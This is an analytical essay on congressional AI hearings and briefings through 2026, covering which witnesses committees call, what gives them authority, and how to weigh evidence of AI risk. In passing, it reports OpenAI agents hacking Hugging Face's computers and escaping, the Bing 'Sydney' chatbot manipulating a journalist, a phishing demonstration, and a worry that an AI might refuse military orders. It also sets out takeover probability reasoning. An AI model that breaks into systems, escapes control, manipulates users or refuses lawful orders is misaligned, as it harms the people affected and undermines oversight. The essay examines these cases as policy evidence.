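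Company chiefs also return to testify. Altman and Smith both appeared in Blumenthal's series. They testified again in 2025, before Senator Ted Cruz, according to *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Many AI hearings now concern the technology's uses and side effects, and their witnesses need not know how a model works. Hill Heat's *Assessing Policy Options to Increase Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) lists a think-tank fellow, Google's head of energy policy and a professor of sustainability as witnesses at a February 2026 hearing on building data centres. Hill Heat's *AI Safety, Productivity, and Health Care* (2026) lists executives from Rad AI and Siemens among the witnesses at a Senate subcommittee hearing a week later. "Safety" in that hearing's title meant AI that makes people safer, not the subject AI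 safety researchers study.

Members also hold roundtables, which are less formal than hearings. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes one in April 2026 at which each member shared their own worries about AI. One feared that federal workers were giving chatbots sensitive data, and another that an AI system might refuse a military order on moral grounds. A count of outside experts would miss most of this discussion.

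### A small sample from 2026

Three House hearings give a rough picture of more recent witnesses. To be included, a hearing had to fall between June and December 2026, have AI in its title, and have a complete public witness list. Other committees held AI hearings in the same months, so this is a convenience sample, and a different three hearings could give different proportions.

*House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the witnesses on 4 June as Sandra Joyce of Google, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, Jack Cable of the start-up Corridor Security and Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Frontier AI developers founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to work on safety.

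On 1 December a subcommittee of the House Science Committee considered how AI was improving American lives. The committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) lists as witnesses the mathematician Terence Tao, the head of a veterans' group and the founders of two biotechnology companies. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* announces the last hearing, on encryption and major AI incidents, for 10 December. That committee has called witnesses from two security companies and a cybersecurity industry coalition, as well as Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute.

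The table compares these 12 witnesses with those from the earlier hearings and sorts everyone by their affiliation on the list. The uncertain figures in the middle column come from Mitchell's entry.

| Listed affiliation | House Science, 2019 | Six Senate hearings, 2023–24 | Three House hearings, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 1 | 9 or 10 | 6 |
| Industry association | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| University | 1 | 7 | 1 |
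| Campaign, research or membership group | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Government or national laboratory | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Former company staff | 0 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 21 | 12 |

Companies supplied a little under half of the Senate's witnesses and exactly half of those in the 2026 sample, while the share from universities fell from a third to a twelfth. This drop does not show that Congress as a whole now calls fewer academics, because the two sets of hearings are not directly comparable. Republicans chaired the House hearings and a Democrat chaired the Senate series. Two of the three House hearings were also about cybersecurity, where much of the practical knowledge is in private firms.

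Blumenthal's first three hearings had witnesses from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia, but in the 2026 sample only Google builds frontier models. The other five companies work in security or biotechnology. A biotechnology executive can describe what AI does for drug research and has less reason than Altman to defend the companies that make the models, but cannot tell a committee how those models behaved in their developers' own tests.

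No AI safety researcher appears among the 12, unless Meserole counts as one. Committees heard from such researchers at other hearings that autumn, after OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face's computers in July 2026. On 30 September, a Senate subcommittee under Josh Hawley, a Republican, held a hearing on "rogue AI". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify.

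The senators instead heard from people including Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, and Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown. Kokotajlo complained that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had been able to investigate only one of several such incidents and had six days on OpenAI's premises to do so. The private briefing that Senator Bernie Sanders planned for two weeks earlier had a similar origin, since Stan identifies Ajeya Cotra, one of its three speakers, as an investigator of the Hugging Face attack.

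Although Hawley chaired the subcommittee, he did not get Altman to attend. The minority party has even less power to get company heads to testify. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that House Democrats wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath but needed Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, to arrange it. The minority has a right to call witnesses only at hearings the majority has decided to hold, so the Democrats sent written questions.

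### Who is seldom called

The most surprising absence is federal officials, who made up a quarter of all congressional witnesses between 1960 and 2018. At that rate, there would have been about eight among the 33 people in the Senate series and the 2026 sample, but there were none. Committees sometimes question officials about AI at separate hearings, as the House Science Committee did in January 2026 with Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science policy. Even so, the gap is what one would expect if committees learn about AI mainly from companies.

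Experts from other countries are also rare. Bengio, who works in Montreal, is the only academic from a foreign institution in either Leach's table or the guest lists of the last eight Insight Forums. Foreign companies were slightly better represented at the forums, which had guests from the Canadian developer Cohere and the Swedish defence company Saab.

Judging by names, four of Leach's 21 witnesses were women, and two of the four testified at the final hearing. Women held about 30 per cent of the 143 places at the last eight forums. Their share was highest, at half, in the meeting on AI in areas such as housing, health and finance, and lowest, at 3 of 16, in the one on privacy and liability. Women were 3 of the 4 witnesses in the 2019 sample and 5 of the 12 in the 2026 sample. Those two samples are too small to show a trend, but the Senate heard mostly from men in its 2023 and 2024 hearings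 on AI.

Of the five professors in Leach's table, two are computer scientists, and the others work in law, journalism and psychology. The series had no economist or sociologist, although senators asked about jobs and social harm, but the forums included economists such as Daron Acemoglu and Anton Korinek at the workforce meeting. The film-maker Justine Bateman pointed out that Stiehm was the only artist among the 43 guests at the first two forums.

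Unions had no witness in either the Senate series or the 2026 sample. They may testify more often before committees that deal with labour. *Field Hearing* (House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats, 2026) lists four witnesses at a July session in Augusta, Georgia: an officer of a communications workers' union, a biotechnology founder, a farm manager and a professor of AI and health.

None of the 33 is listed as a person harmed by an AI system. This is weak evidence that none had been harmed, because the lists give only a job title and an employer, and a witness listed by job may also have been wrongly refused a loan. A researcher would have to read each witness's testimony to find out how often Congress hears from people harmed by AI.

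## What gives a witness authority

A witness list gives each person's job title, while a transcript also records which questions members asked that person and whether they accepted the answers. On 16 May 2023, senators treated Altman, Montgomery and Marcus quite differently, although all three witnesses had taken the same oath and sat through the same session of more than two hours of questions.

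### Running a frontier developer

Altman got most of the attention. In the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, eight of the first twelve senators to ask questions put their first one to him. Two began with Montgomery and none with Marcus. Marsha Blackburn and Jon Ossoff questioned only Altman. The opening of *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), a press release from the office of Sen. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, mentions "leaders in the A.I. space" and names only Altman.

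Many of the questions put only to Altman were about OpenAI's own conduct. Blackburn asked how the company would pay musicians whose songs it used. Amy Klobuchar complained that ChatGPT had invented the address of a polling place, and Lindsey Graham asked whether anyone had ever sued OpenAI. In replying, Altman was answering for his company as well as informing the committee, and the other two witnesses could hardly have done that for him.

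Ossoff said any AI statute would need a section defining what it covered, and he invited Altman to "take a stab at it". Altman said the easiest test would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but he preferred a test of capabilities. When Ossoff pressed for examples, Altman suggested the ability to change people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents. A developer is well placed to explain both options, but the choice would also decide which of OpenAI's competitors needed a licence. Ossoff did not ask Marcus or Montgomery for their definitions.

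Altman kept pointing out the limits of his knowledge. He told Graham that he lacked the legal expertise to say whether a person harmed by ChatGPT could sue, and that military uses were far outside his field. He said the same about privacy law, to which Ossoff replied, "I'd still like you to weigh in." Marcus likewise told Chris Coons that global politics was not his speciality and that he did not feel qualified to say which international body should lead. Coons, who was out of time, thanked him and moved on. Two exchanges are thin evidence, but Ossoff treated Altman as an authority on privacy law even after Altman had said it was outside his expertise.

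John Kennedy of Louisiana began by supposing that many members of Congress do not understand AI, then asked the witnesses what rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". When Montgomery called for transparency, Kennedy interrupted to ask what she meant. Marcus proposed a safety review like the one for new drugs, which Kennedy called a good idea, though he was not sure he agreed with it. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models, a set of safety tests and independent audits. Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer those rules.

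Kennedy asked Altman about his qualifications, and Altman replied as if he had been offered a post: "I love my current job." People laughed. Kennedy then asked whether anyone else would be qualified, and Altman said he would be happy to send recommendations. Kennedy may have been half joking, but he had asked the head of a company that would need a licence who should grant it. He did not ask Marcus, who had also just proposed a new agency. Kennedy also asked whether Altman made a lot of money. Altman said he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI, which must have helped him look disinterested.

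Schneider, whom Leach cites, argues that if people believe only those who fully understand a technology can regulate it, its makers gain undue influence over the rules. This exchange fits that argument well, since Kennedy began by talking about Congress's ignorance and ended by taking names from a developer. Earlier in the hearing, Dick Durbin had also doubted that Congress could respond quickly or with enough expertise.

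Altman gained further standing by asking for regulation. Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for it, and called the day historic. Blumenthal hoped the rest of the industry would follow the example of OpenAI and IBM, and mentioned that both companies had also met privately with senators. Cory Booker also referred to an earlier conversation with Altman. Evidently, meetings that left no transcript had already shaped some senators' views of him.

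### Holding a policy or legal post

Montgomery's authority came from the roles she held. Coons mentioned her seat on IBM's ethics board before asking whether the European Union's approach to AI law was the right one. She said it was very close to what IBM wanted, which was to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. People in such roles know how a large company complies with rules, which is useful to anyone drafting them, but they are also paid to present their employer's position.

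When Montgomery said she did not think the country needed a new agency for AI, Graham attributed her opinion to her employer, cutting in with "So, IBM says we don't need an agency. Interesting." He told Altman, who did want an agency, that he was on the right track. It is unclear from the transcript whether Graham distrusted Montgomery's position at IBM or simply disliked her answer, but her job there gave him an easy way to discount it. Booker was gentler. He disclosed that both his parents had worked for IBM, then got Montgomery to agree that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency.

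### Having been harmed

None of the three testified as someone harmed by an AI system. Such people appeared only in other speakers' stories. Marcus told the senators about a law professor falsely accused of sexual harassment by a chatbot, and about a person who died by suicide after a chatbot seemed to encourage it. Graham described a mother who had complained three times to a social media company before her bullied child killed herself. Speakers who retell a case this way gain persuasive force from it and also decide what it is meant to prove. Marcus used his examples to argue that current systems are unreliable, and Graham used his to argue that people should be able to sue.

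People harmed by technology have spoken for themselves at other hearings, such as Durbin's on children's online safety. In September 2025, parents whose teenage sons had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots testified before a Senate subcommittee that Hawley chaired. A parent who has read the messages knows things about the case that no professor does, but will find it much harder to show how often this happens or which design decision caused it, so a company can express sympathy and then say that the case is not typical.

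### Having left the company

Blumenthal's last hearing, on 17 September 2024, relied on witnesses with inside experience of AI companies. The witness list in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) identifies William Saunders as a former member of OpenAI's technical staff and Margaret Mitchell as a former Google researcher, although Mitchell was then working at Hugging Face, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024). The committee listed Helen Toner, who had sat on OpenAI's board, and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta, under their current posts at a Georgetown University research centre and a Californian policy group respectively.

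Only Saunders had plainly resigned in protest. Google had dismissed Mitchell in 2021, and Toner left OpenAI's board in November 2023 after it tried and failed to remove Altman. The hearing was meant to draw on "experts of conviction", a phrase quoted by Whistleblower Network News. Resigning in protest gives evidence of a person's beliefs that being forced out does not, though a committee might understandably treat all four witnesses alike.

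*Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) opens with his three years at OpenAI, so the senators knew what he had been in a position to see. He also told them he left because he had "lost faith", as TechTarget quotes him, that the company would make responsible decisions on its own about artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

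Resigning from a leading developer adds to a researcher's credibility because it means giving up a large salary and often the chance of more shares. Few people would do that for a worry they did not really have. Economists call this a costly signal. Leaving also frees the witness from an employer who might object to the testimony. When a scientist still at the company praises its safety work, a senator cannot tell whether the praise is sincere.

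The former insiders could also contradict their old employers on matters of fact. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024) quotes Saunders as saying, "Security was not prioritized when I was at OpenAI." An outsider could only have suspected that. Harris challenged the impression that had so struck Durbin sixteen months earlier. *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety* quotes him as saying that companies call for regulation while their lobbyists arrive "with the goal of killing or hobbling every piece of legislation". If he was right, the senators should not have given Altman much credit for asking to be regulated.

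It helped that the witnesses explained things well. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, a first-hand account, describes testimony full of analogies for a lay audience, including the assurance that the horse had not yet left the barn.

A personal sacrifice is evidence that a witness is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Those who leave in protest are also an unusual sample, because employees who trust the company tend to stay. A panel of people who left therefore doesn't show much about how many of their colleagues agree with them. Saunders also went beyond what he had seen when he said that the whole industry was under pressure to deploy quickly. That may well be true, but three years at one company are not much evidence for it. Listeners face the same problem with Daniel Kokotajlo, who also presented himself as a former OpenAI employee in 2026.

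By September 2026, a resignation could move Congress before the person resigning had testified anywhere. That month Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit Anthropic because, in Coxon's view, neither company took the dangers of AI seriously. Coxon's post about it on X spread widely. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, described the alarm in Congress that week over warnings from Anthropic insiders and quoted a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency".

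### Scientific eminence

Senator Rosemary Moodie, who chairs the Canadian Senate's social affairs and science committee, introduced Geoffrey Hinton in one sentence on 26 February 2026. She called him the 2024 Nobel laureate in physics and added, "we'll call him the 'Godfather of AI'" (Senate of Canada, 2026). His prize was in physics, but her committee was studying privacy, ethics, data governance and the social effects of AI. According to Fortune (2026), Hinton told an audience in New York that he had wondered about the odds of the prize going to "a theoretical psychologist hiding in computer science", and put them at one in two million.

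Moodie's two labels give Hinton authority in different ways. People outside the field can infer from a Nobel Prize that experts in it think highly of him. "Godfather" suggests that he made AI and should know what it will do. The nickname is especially effective when he is worried about AI. An audience member at a talk that Hinton gave at Georgetown with Bernie Sanders told The Hoya, the student newspaper, that it felt as though the person who had created AI and should be advocating for it most was saying that it would take over the world. Hinton also left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and that resignation gives him some authority as well.

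A witness list can leave out a witness's awards. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, lists Yoshua Bengio's posts at a Montreal university and at Mila, the AI institute he founded, but does not mention his Turing Award alongside them.

### The private briefing of September 2026

Sanders had Coxon's post in mind when he wrote to his fellow senators that September. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he invited them to a one-hour private briefing on 16 September with "some of the leading experts in the world": Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra.

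The meeting took place. Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("Artificial Intelligence"), a story for the Greek edition of HuffPost, reports that Hinton attended the closed session at the Capitol and warned as he left that there was perhaps a year left to set limits. Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, reports that Tegmark said after "a bipartisan Senate briefing" that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington, so he very likely attended too. The only evidence that Cotra attended is the announcement. There seems to be no public list of the senators who came. According to an automatic summary attached to Fourlis's story, the Republican Rand Paul objected to Hinton's idea of requiring off-switches in advanced models, but this does not show that Paul attended.

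The three speakers had different qualifications. Hinton had his prize and his part in inventing the technology. Tegmark is a physicist who also runs an advocacy group, the Future of Life Institute. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023), for Schumer's forum on innovation, he listed his presidency of the institute first and his MIT professorship second, and said he belonged to a centre at MIT for AI and fundamental physics. Cirrone's headline kept only "MIT professor". Someone who read only the headline would expect a detached academic, and would not learn that Tegmark had a cause to promote or that he did research on AI.

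Cotra had the narrowest claim to authority and perhaps the best. Common Dreams calls her an AI safety researcher who helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, in an inquiry that METR published that August. She could tell senators what the evidence showed about one event because she had examined it herself, and she did not work for OpenAI. Such an investigator still sees only what the company agrees to show. Knowing how one group of agents escaped also does not establish how likely another escape is or what Congress should do about it.

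Curi called the briefing bipartisan, but that was truer of the guests in the audience than of the views presented. Stan noted that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. By contrast, company leaders had dominated Schumer's first forum. Sanders had also made up his mind before the briefing. On 3 September, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A week after the briefing, he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the bill, which would also create a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

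Sanders knew at least two of his experts well. He had appeared with Hinton at Georgetown ten months earlier (Combs, 2025, *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment*), and Tegmark had been one of four speakers on a panel he held in April 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* reports that all four thought prominent warnings were not overstated, such as Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Tegmark put the chance higher. Because Sanders shares their view and picked the panel, agreement among its four members is weak evidence of what specialists in general believe.

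An affiliation can also reduce a witness's authority, as the April event showed. Two of the speakers came from Chinese institutions. Pekingnology, a newsletter on China, describes the criticism that followed, including a Fox News report that Sanders was drawing scrutiny for "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials". That objection was to who the experts were, not to their claims about AI.

### What builders know and do not know

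The case for hearing from developers is strong. Marcus, one of their best-known critics, conceded part of it in May 2023 when he complained that outsiders could not tell what data had gone into GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. "I guess Sam knows, but the rest of us do not," he said. A developer also knows what it found in testing before release and how customers use the product. Altman told the senators that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 and could detect users generating false election messages in bulk. An outside researcher can examine a finished model but cannot see most of this.

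The chief executive is not necessarily the right person to ask. Altman had no usage figures to hand for Jukebox, OpenAI's music generator, and had not heard of SoundExchange, the royalty scheme that Blackburn wanted him to consider. An engineer like Saunders may know more about how a system works but much less about why the company released it. Marcus instead concluded from the same gap in knowledge that independent scientists should get access to models before release. That would make committees less dependent on what developers chose to tell them.

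Skill in building a system does not make anyone an authority on law or economics, as the hearing showed. Blumenthal quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman responded about jobs, saying that GPT-4 was good at "tasks, not jobs" and that future jobs would be better, as they had been after earlier technological revolutions. Marcus answered that the past was no guarantee and that nobody knew how long the change would take. Montgomery talked about IBM's training courses. None of them was a labour economist or cited a study of employment.

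Marcus then remarked that unemployment was not really Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had yet to say what was. Altman only then told the committee that his worst fear was the industry causing "significant harm to the world". If Altman had been evading the question, Blumenthal missed it, and Marcus, a second specialist witness, caught it.

Forecasting is a harder case. Developers know what they are training now, and their predictions for the next year or so deserve more weight than an outsider's. Over longer periods, technical skill seems to help much less. Marcus, speaking loosely, guessed in 2023 that AGI might be fifty years off. Paul Christiano, one of the most respected researchers in AI safety, long believed that progress would be fairly gradual and that people would make the technology safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026)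 reports that by September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Changing his mind in public speaks well of him, but a committee that had relied on his expertise a few years earlier would have heard a much less alarming forecast.

### Should eminent scientists speak on social effects?

Hinton is a good example for people who think laureates should keep to their own subject. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Software did become good at reading scans, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists. Hinton knew what neural networks could learn, but hospital hiring also depends on costs, liability, patients' demands and the other work radiologists do. He has continued to make forecasts, and Ma (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton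 predicts 2026 will see the technology get*, reports his prediction that AI would become able to "replace many other jobs" in 2026. By Collins and Evans's standard, he has no special authority on wages and hiring.

Expecting scientists to speak only within their established expertise seems too strict for a new technology. An economist estimating AI's effect on employment has to assume something about what the systems will be able to do, and needs people like Geoffrey Hinton to inform that assumption. There is also no established body of experts on what happens when machines become more capable than people, because it has never happened. If scientists kept quiet until such experts existed, lawmakers would hear mostly from the companies. Fame also helps get lawmakers' attention. Senator Bernie Sanders complained in April 2026 that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat, and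 a Nobel laureate is more likely than a little-known sociologist to persuade senators to spend an hour on one.

A committee cannot rely on fame to decide which famous scientist to believe. Fortune (2023) observed that computer scientists who had laid the foundations of modern AI were warning of its dangers but did not agree on what those dangers were. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed the fear that AI will take over. A chair who invites one of the three therefore largely chooses which view the committee will hear.

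It is reasonable, then, to give a scientist like Hinton a good deal of weight on whether a system could deceive the people who run it, and much less on what Congress should do about it. Marcus respected this distinction better than most. He recommended a licensing system modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines, but told Senator Mazie Hirono at the same time that he was not an expert on that. Cirrone reports that Tegmark also wanted an "FDA for AI". People who study regulators are the ones to ask whether drug approval is a good model for software that its makers revise every few weeks, since neither a psychologist like Marcus nor a physicist like Tegmark learns this from his own research.

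## What counts as evidence of AI risk

Even a witness with an impressive title or prize has to give a committee some reason to believe a warning or reassurance about AI. Witnesses have offered senators demonstrations, test results, accounts of real incidents, company documents, personal stories, analogies and forecasts. A senator without technical training can check most of these, or at least find out who could.

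### From cloned voices to nuclear reactors

Blumenthal opened the May 2023 hearing with a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken in a convincing clone of his voice, which software had made from his floor speeches. At the follow-up hearing on 25 July 2023, he recalled that the recording had "mesmerized and deeply frightened a lot of people", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. A live demonstration shows that something is possible, but not how often it works, how much skill it takes or whether criminals use it. A senator can ask how many attempts failed first, and have an aide try it with another voice.

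The same questions apply to a demonstration that Russell described to the Insight Forum on catastrophic risk in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023). A member of the UK AI Safety Institute had shown a language model writing to a Harvard student about unpaid fees, with a link to a fake login page that captured passwords. The student was fictional, so the demonstration did not test whether a real student would be deceived.

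Test results are stronger evidence if other people can repeat the test. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), given to senators that July, describes his group's work on programs that play the board game Go far better than any human. An average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play. The group had published its method, so a committee could ask any specialist to try it.

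Dario Amodei's test results were much harder to check. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, described the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing. The secrecy was reasonable because the details might help an attacker, but it kept other scientists from judging the work. A senator could have taken an independent biologist to the briefing and asked how well people did with only a search engine. The testers' skill also matters, because a reassuring result from weak testers may only mean that they missed the danger. Blumenthal mentioned another company that had apparently used graduate students for the same job.

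It is usually easier to establish what happened in a documented incident than why it happened. In February 2023 a chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which called itself Sydney, told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he did not love his wife. Russell cited this as a sign that language models may pick up goals from the human writing they imitate. Anyone can read the conversation, so there is no doubt about what the chatbot wrote. It is less clear whether the chatbot had a goal, and Russell himself wrote that nobody understood how such models work inside. A committee can ask for the complete logs and invite a second expert to explain them.

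Company documents can show what a firm intends or what it knows. When senators asked about misinformation, Amodei pointed to the published "constitution", a list of principles that Anthropic uses to train its model Claude. He added that the model would not necessarily follow it. A committee needs internal papers to learn what a company knows, and it can request or, in some cases, subpoena them. Russell said that revelations from Facebook a few years earlier suggested the company knew about effects on public opinion that outside researchers lacked the data to study.

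At the July hearing, Senator Marsha Blackburn told how the country singer Martina McBride had tried to build a playlist on Spotify and had to refresh the suggestions 13 times before a song by a woman came up. Researchers have tested by email whether legislators respond more to stories or to expert facts, but a story can also suggest what to investigate. An aide could ask fifty people to repeat McBride's search from new accounts and count the results. Hawley entered into the record a newspaper article about Kenyan contractors who had screened violent and abusive text for ChatGPT. The article put their average pay at between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour. OpenAI said it had believed they earned over $12, and payroll records could show what they were paid.

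Analogies are the hardest evidence to check, because a speaker can choose a past case whose outcome supports their view. Blumenthal warned against underestimating new technology by quoting the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at a technology think tank, compared fears about AI to the unrealized fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

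When a witness compares AI risk to an earlier fear, a legislator can ask whether the kind of evidence that settled the earlier case also exists for AI. Physicists could answer fears about particle colliders by pointing out that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without harm. Nobody has a comparable record for machines more capable than people. Russell's comparison with nuclear power holds up better because he also said where it fails. As he understood it, regulators once asked reactor designers to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and later changed that to once in 10 million years. Engineers could meet the standard because they understood reactors, but Russell said that the understanding of AI was still in its infancy.

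Blumenthal and Hawley preferred to compare AI with social media, which Congress had failed to regulate in time. Because that comparison is about Congress, it is a fair argument for acting sooner, but it is not evidence of which AI systems are dangerous.

### Where the numbers of July 2023 came from

At the July hearing, Blumenthal welcomed Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Russell as "three true experts" and called their written views "objective, fact-based". Each gave the senators at least one striking number. Amodei warned that in two to three years AI might supply every missing step in making a biological weapon, and explained part of his reasoning in writing.

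Amodei measured the power of an AI system roughly by multiplying the number of chips used in training, their speed and the effectiveness of the algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, that their speed doubled every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Together, these rates imply growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or at least 32 times over two years and as much as 8,000 times over three. Amodei did not present this calculation to the senators, and such a wide range suggests that his "straightforward extrapolation" was less exact than it sounded.

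The next step is weaker. Anthropic's study found that the models of 2023 could fill in some of the difficult steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Predicting a date from that finding requires knowing how fast models' skill in biology improves as training grows, and Amodei gave no figures for that. His forecast therefore relied on a well-documented general trend and one private study. He did hedge it, describing "a substantial risk" if nobody put safeguards in place.

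Some of the hedging disappeared during the hearing. Blumenthal, the chair, said he thought all three witnesses agreed that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Amodei replied that the biological risks were likely in two to three years and that truly autonomous models would come later, though perhaps not much later. Bengio said it could be a few years or a couple of decades. Near the end, Amodei told Hawley that for biology he would target "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024". A senator who relied on Blumenthal's summary would have remembered Amodei's forecast as being about superhuman AI rather than biological risks.

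Russell told the senators he had estimated the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more, but he did not explain the figure aloud. A sum that large makes sense only as the present value of income far into the future. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, it equals $700 trillion of extra income a year for ever, or between six and seven times what the world produced in 2023. At 10 per cent, the extra income would have to be twice as large, so a senator could have asked Russell what growth and discount rate he had assumed. Russell used the estimate to explain why companies would keep developing AI, calling it "a huge magnet in the future", and it is not evidence that AI is dangerous.

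Russell told senators in July that, from numbers he had seen, roughly $10 billion a month was going into start-ups trying to build human-level AI. In his December statement, he cited a figure of $20 billion for the first three months of 2023, which is less than $7 billion a month, and credited it to Ian Hogarth, who chaired a British government taskforce on AI. The two figures may cover different periods, but Russell didn't name a source for the larger one when he gave it to the senators.

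Bengio said that by his calculations good regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". He didn't give the calculation or the starting probability. A hundredfold cut could be from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, or from one in 10,000 to one in a million, and Congress might reasonably spend far more to achieve the first.

### The p(doom) round

Schumer convened the eighth Insight Forum on 6 December 2023. In his prepared text, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (Schumer, 2023), he promised to discuss the risks "in concrete and sober terms" and asked guests to avoid comparing AI with fire, electricity, nuclear power or bioweapons. He then gave each of the 17 participants at most thirty seconds to state their p(doom) for artificial general intelligence, along with their "p(hope)".

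The guests had already had a chance to give their reasons, because the organisers had asked for written statements of up to five pages beforehand (Bourgon, *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, 2023). The only accounts of the answers come from people who spoke to reporters afterwards. One participant told Axios that the round was "kind of surreal" and that answers varied widely (*What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, 2023). Some guests declined to give a number, as did Schumer when Axios asked for his.

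Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the danger of losing control of advanced AI. He put his p(doom) in the double digits but told Tech Policy Press that he saw little use in an exact figure. He thought the odds were unacceptably high whether they were those of a coin flip (50 per cent), two heads in a row (25 per cent) or Russian roulette (about 17 per cent). This argument would not persuade someone who thinks the chance is one in a million.

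Russell rejected the question, telling Tech Policy Press that AI doom was "not a probability, it's a decision problem", because people were deciding what would happen, not just forecasting it like the weather. The outcome depends partly on the senators who were asking. A guest could say 10 per cent because the danger seems slight, or because it seems grave but Congress seems likely to act, and the number alone wouldn't show which.

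Legislators still need probabilities to make decisions, so Russell's objection is stronger against an unconditional p(doom) than against estimating probabilities at all. Schumer could have asked how likely a catastrophe was if Congress did nothing, and how likely if it required licences. Bengio's factor of 100 was a rough answer to that question.

Russell also said that the answers of zero "coincided almost perfectly" with the people who had a financial interest, such as those who worked for AI companies or invested in them. Seven of the 17 guests came from companies or investment firms, so the pattern is plausible, but no public list of answers exists to check it. A financial stake does not always lead people to deny the danger. Amodei had told senators in July that he and other AI company heads had signed a statement that the risks were "a challenge humanity should not neglect".

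Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs an investment fund for AI start-ups, argued in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* that there were also incentives to promote fear of AI. He said large companies could use that fear to win rules that kept out smaller rivals, non-profits could use it to raise money, and individuals could earn speaking fees. According to Tech Policy Press, attendees said the group quickly rejected the idea that alarm about AI was a bid for regulatory capture, although Ng and at least one other guest had made a version of that argument in writing.

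Ng also gave the most detailed argument for a very low number. He divided an AI takeover within 100 years into three steps:

- A leading AI system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, which he put at less than 0.1 per cent.
- Other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it, at less than 1 per cent.
- The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, also at less than 1 per cent.

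Multiplying the three numbers gives one chance in 10 million. The method is good because a senator can see which number to dispute. But multiplying is valid only if each later number assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If companies train their systems in similar ways, a flaw in one may well be present in the others, and the second number could be far too low. If all three numbers were ten times higher, the answer would be one in 10,000. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and wanted government agencies to do it properly.

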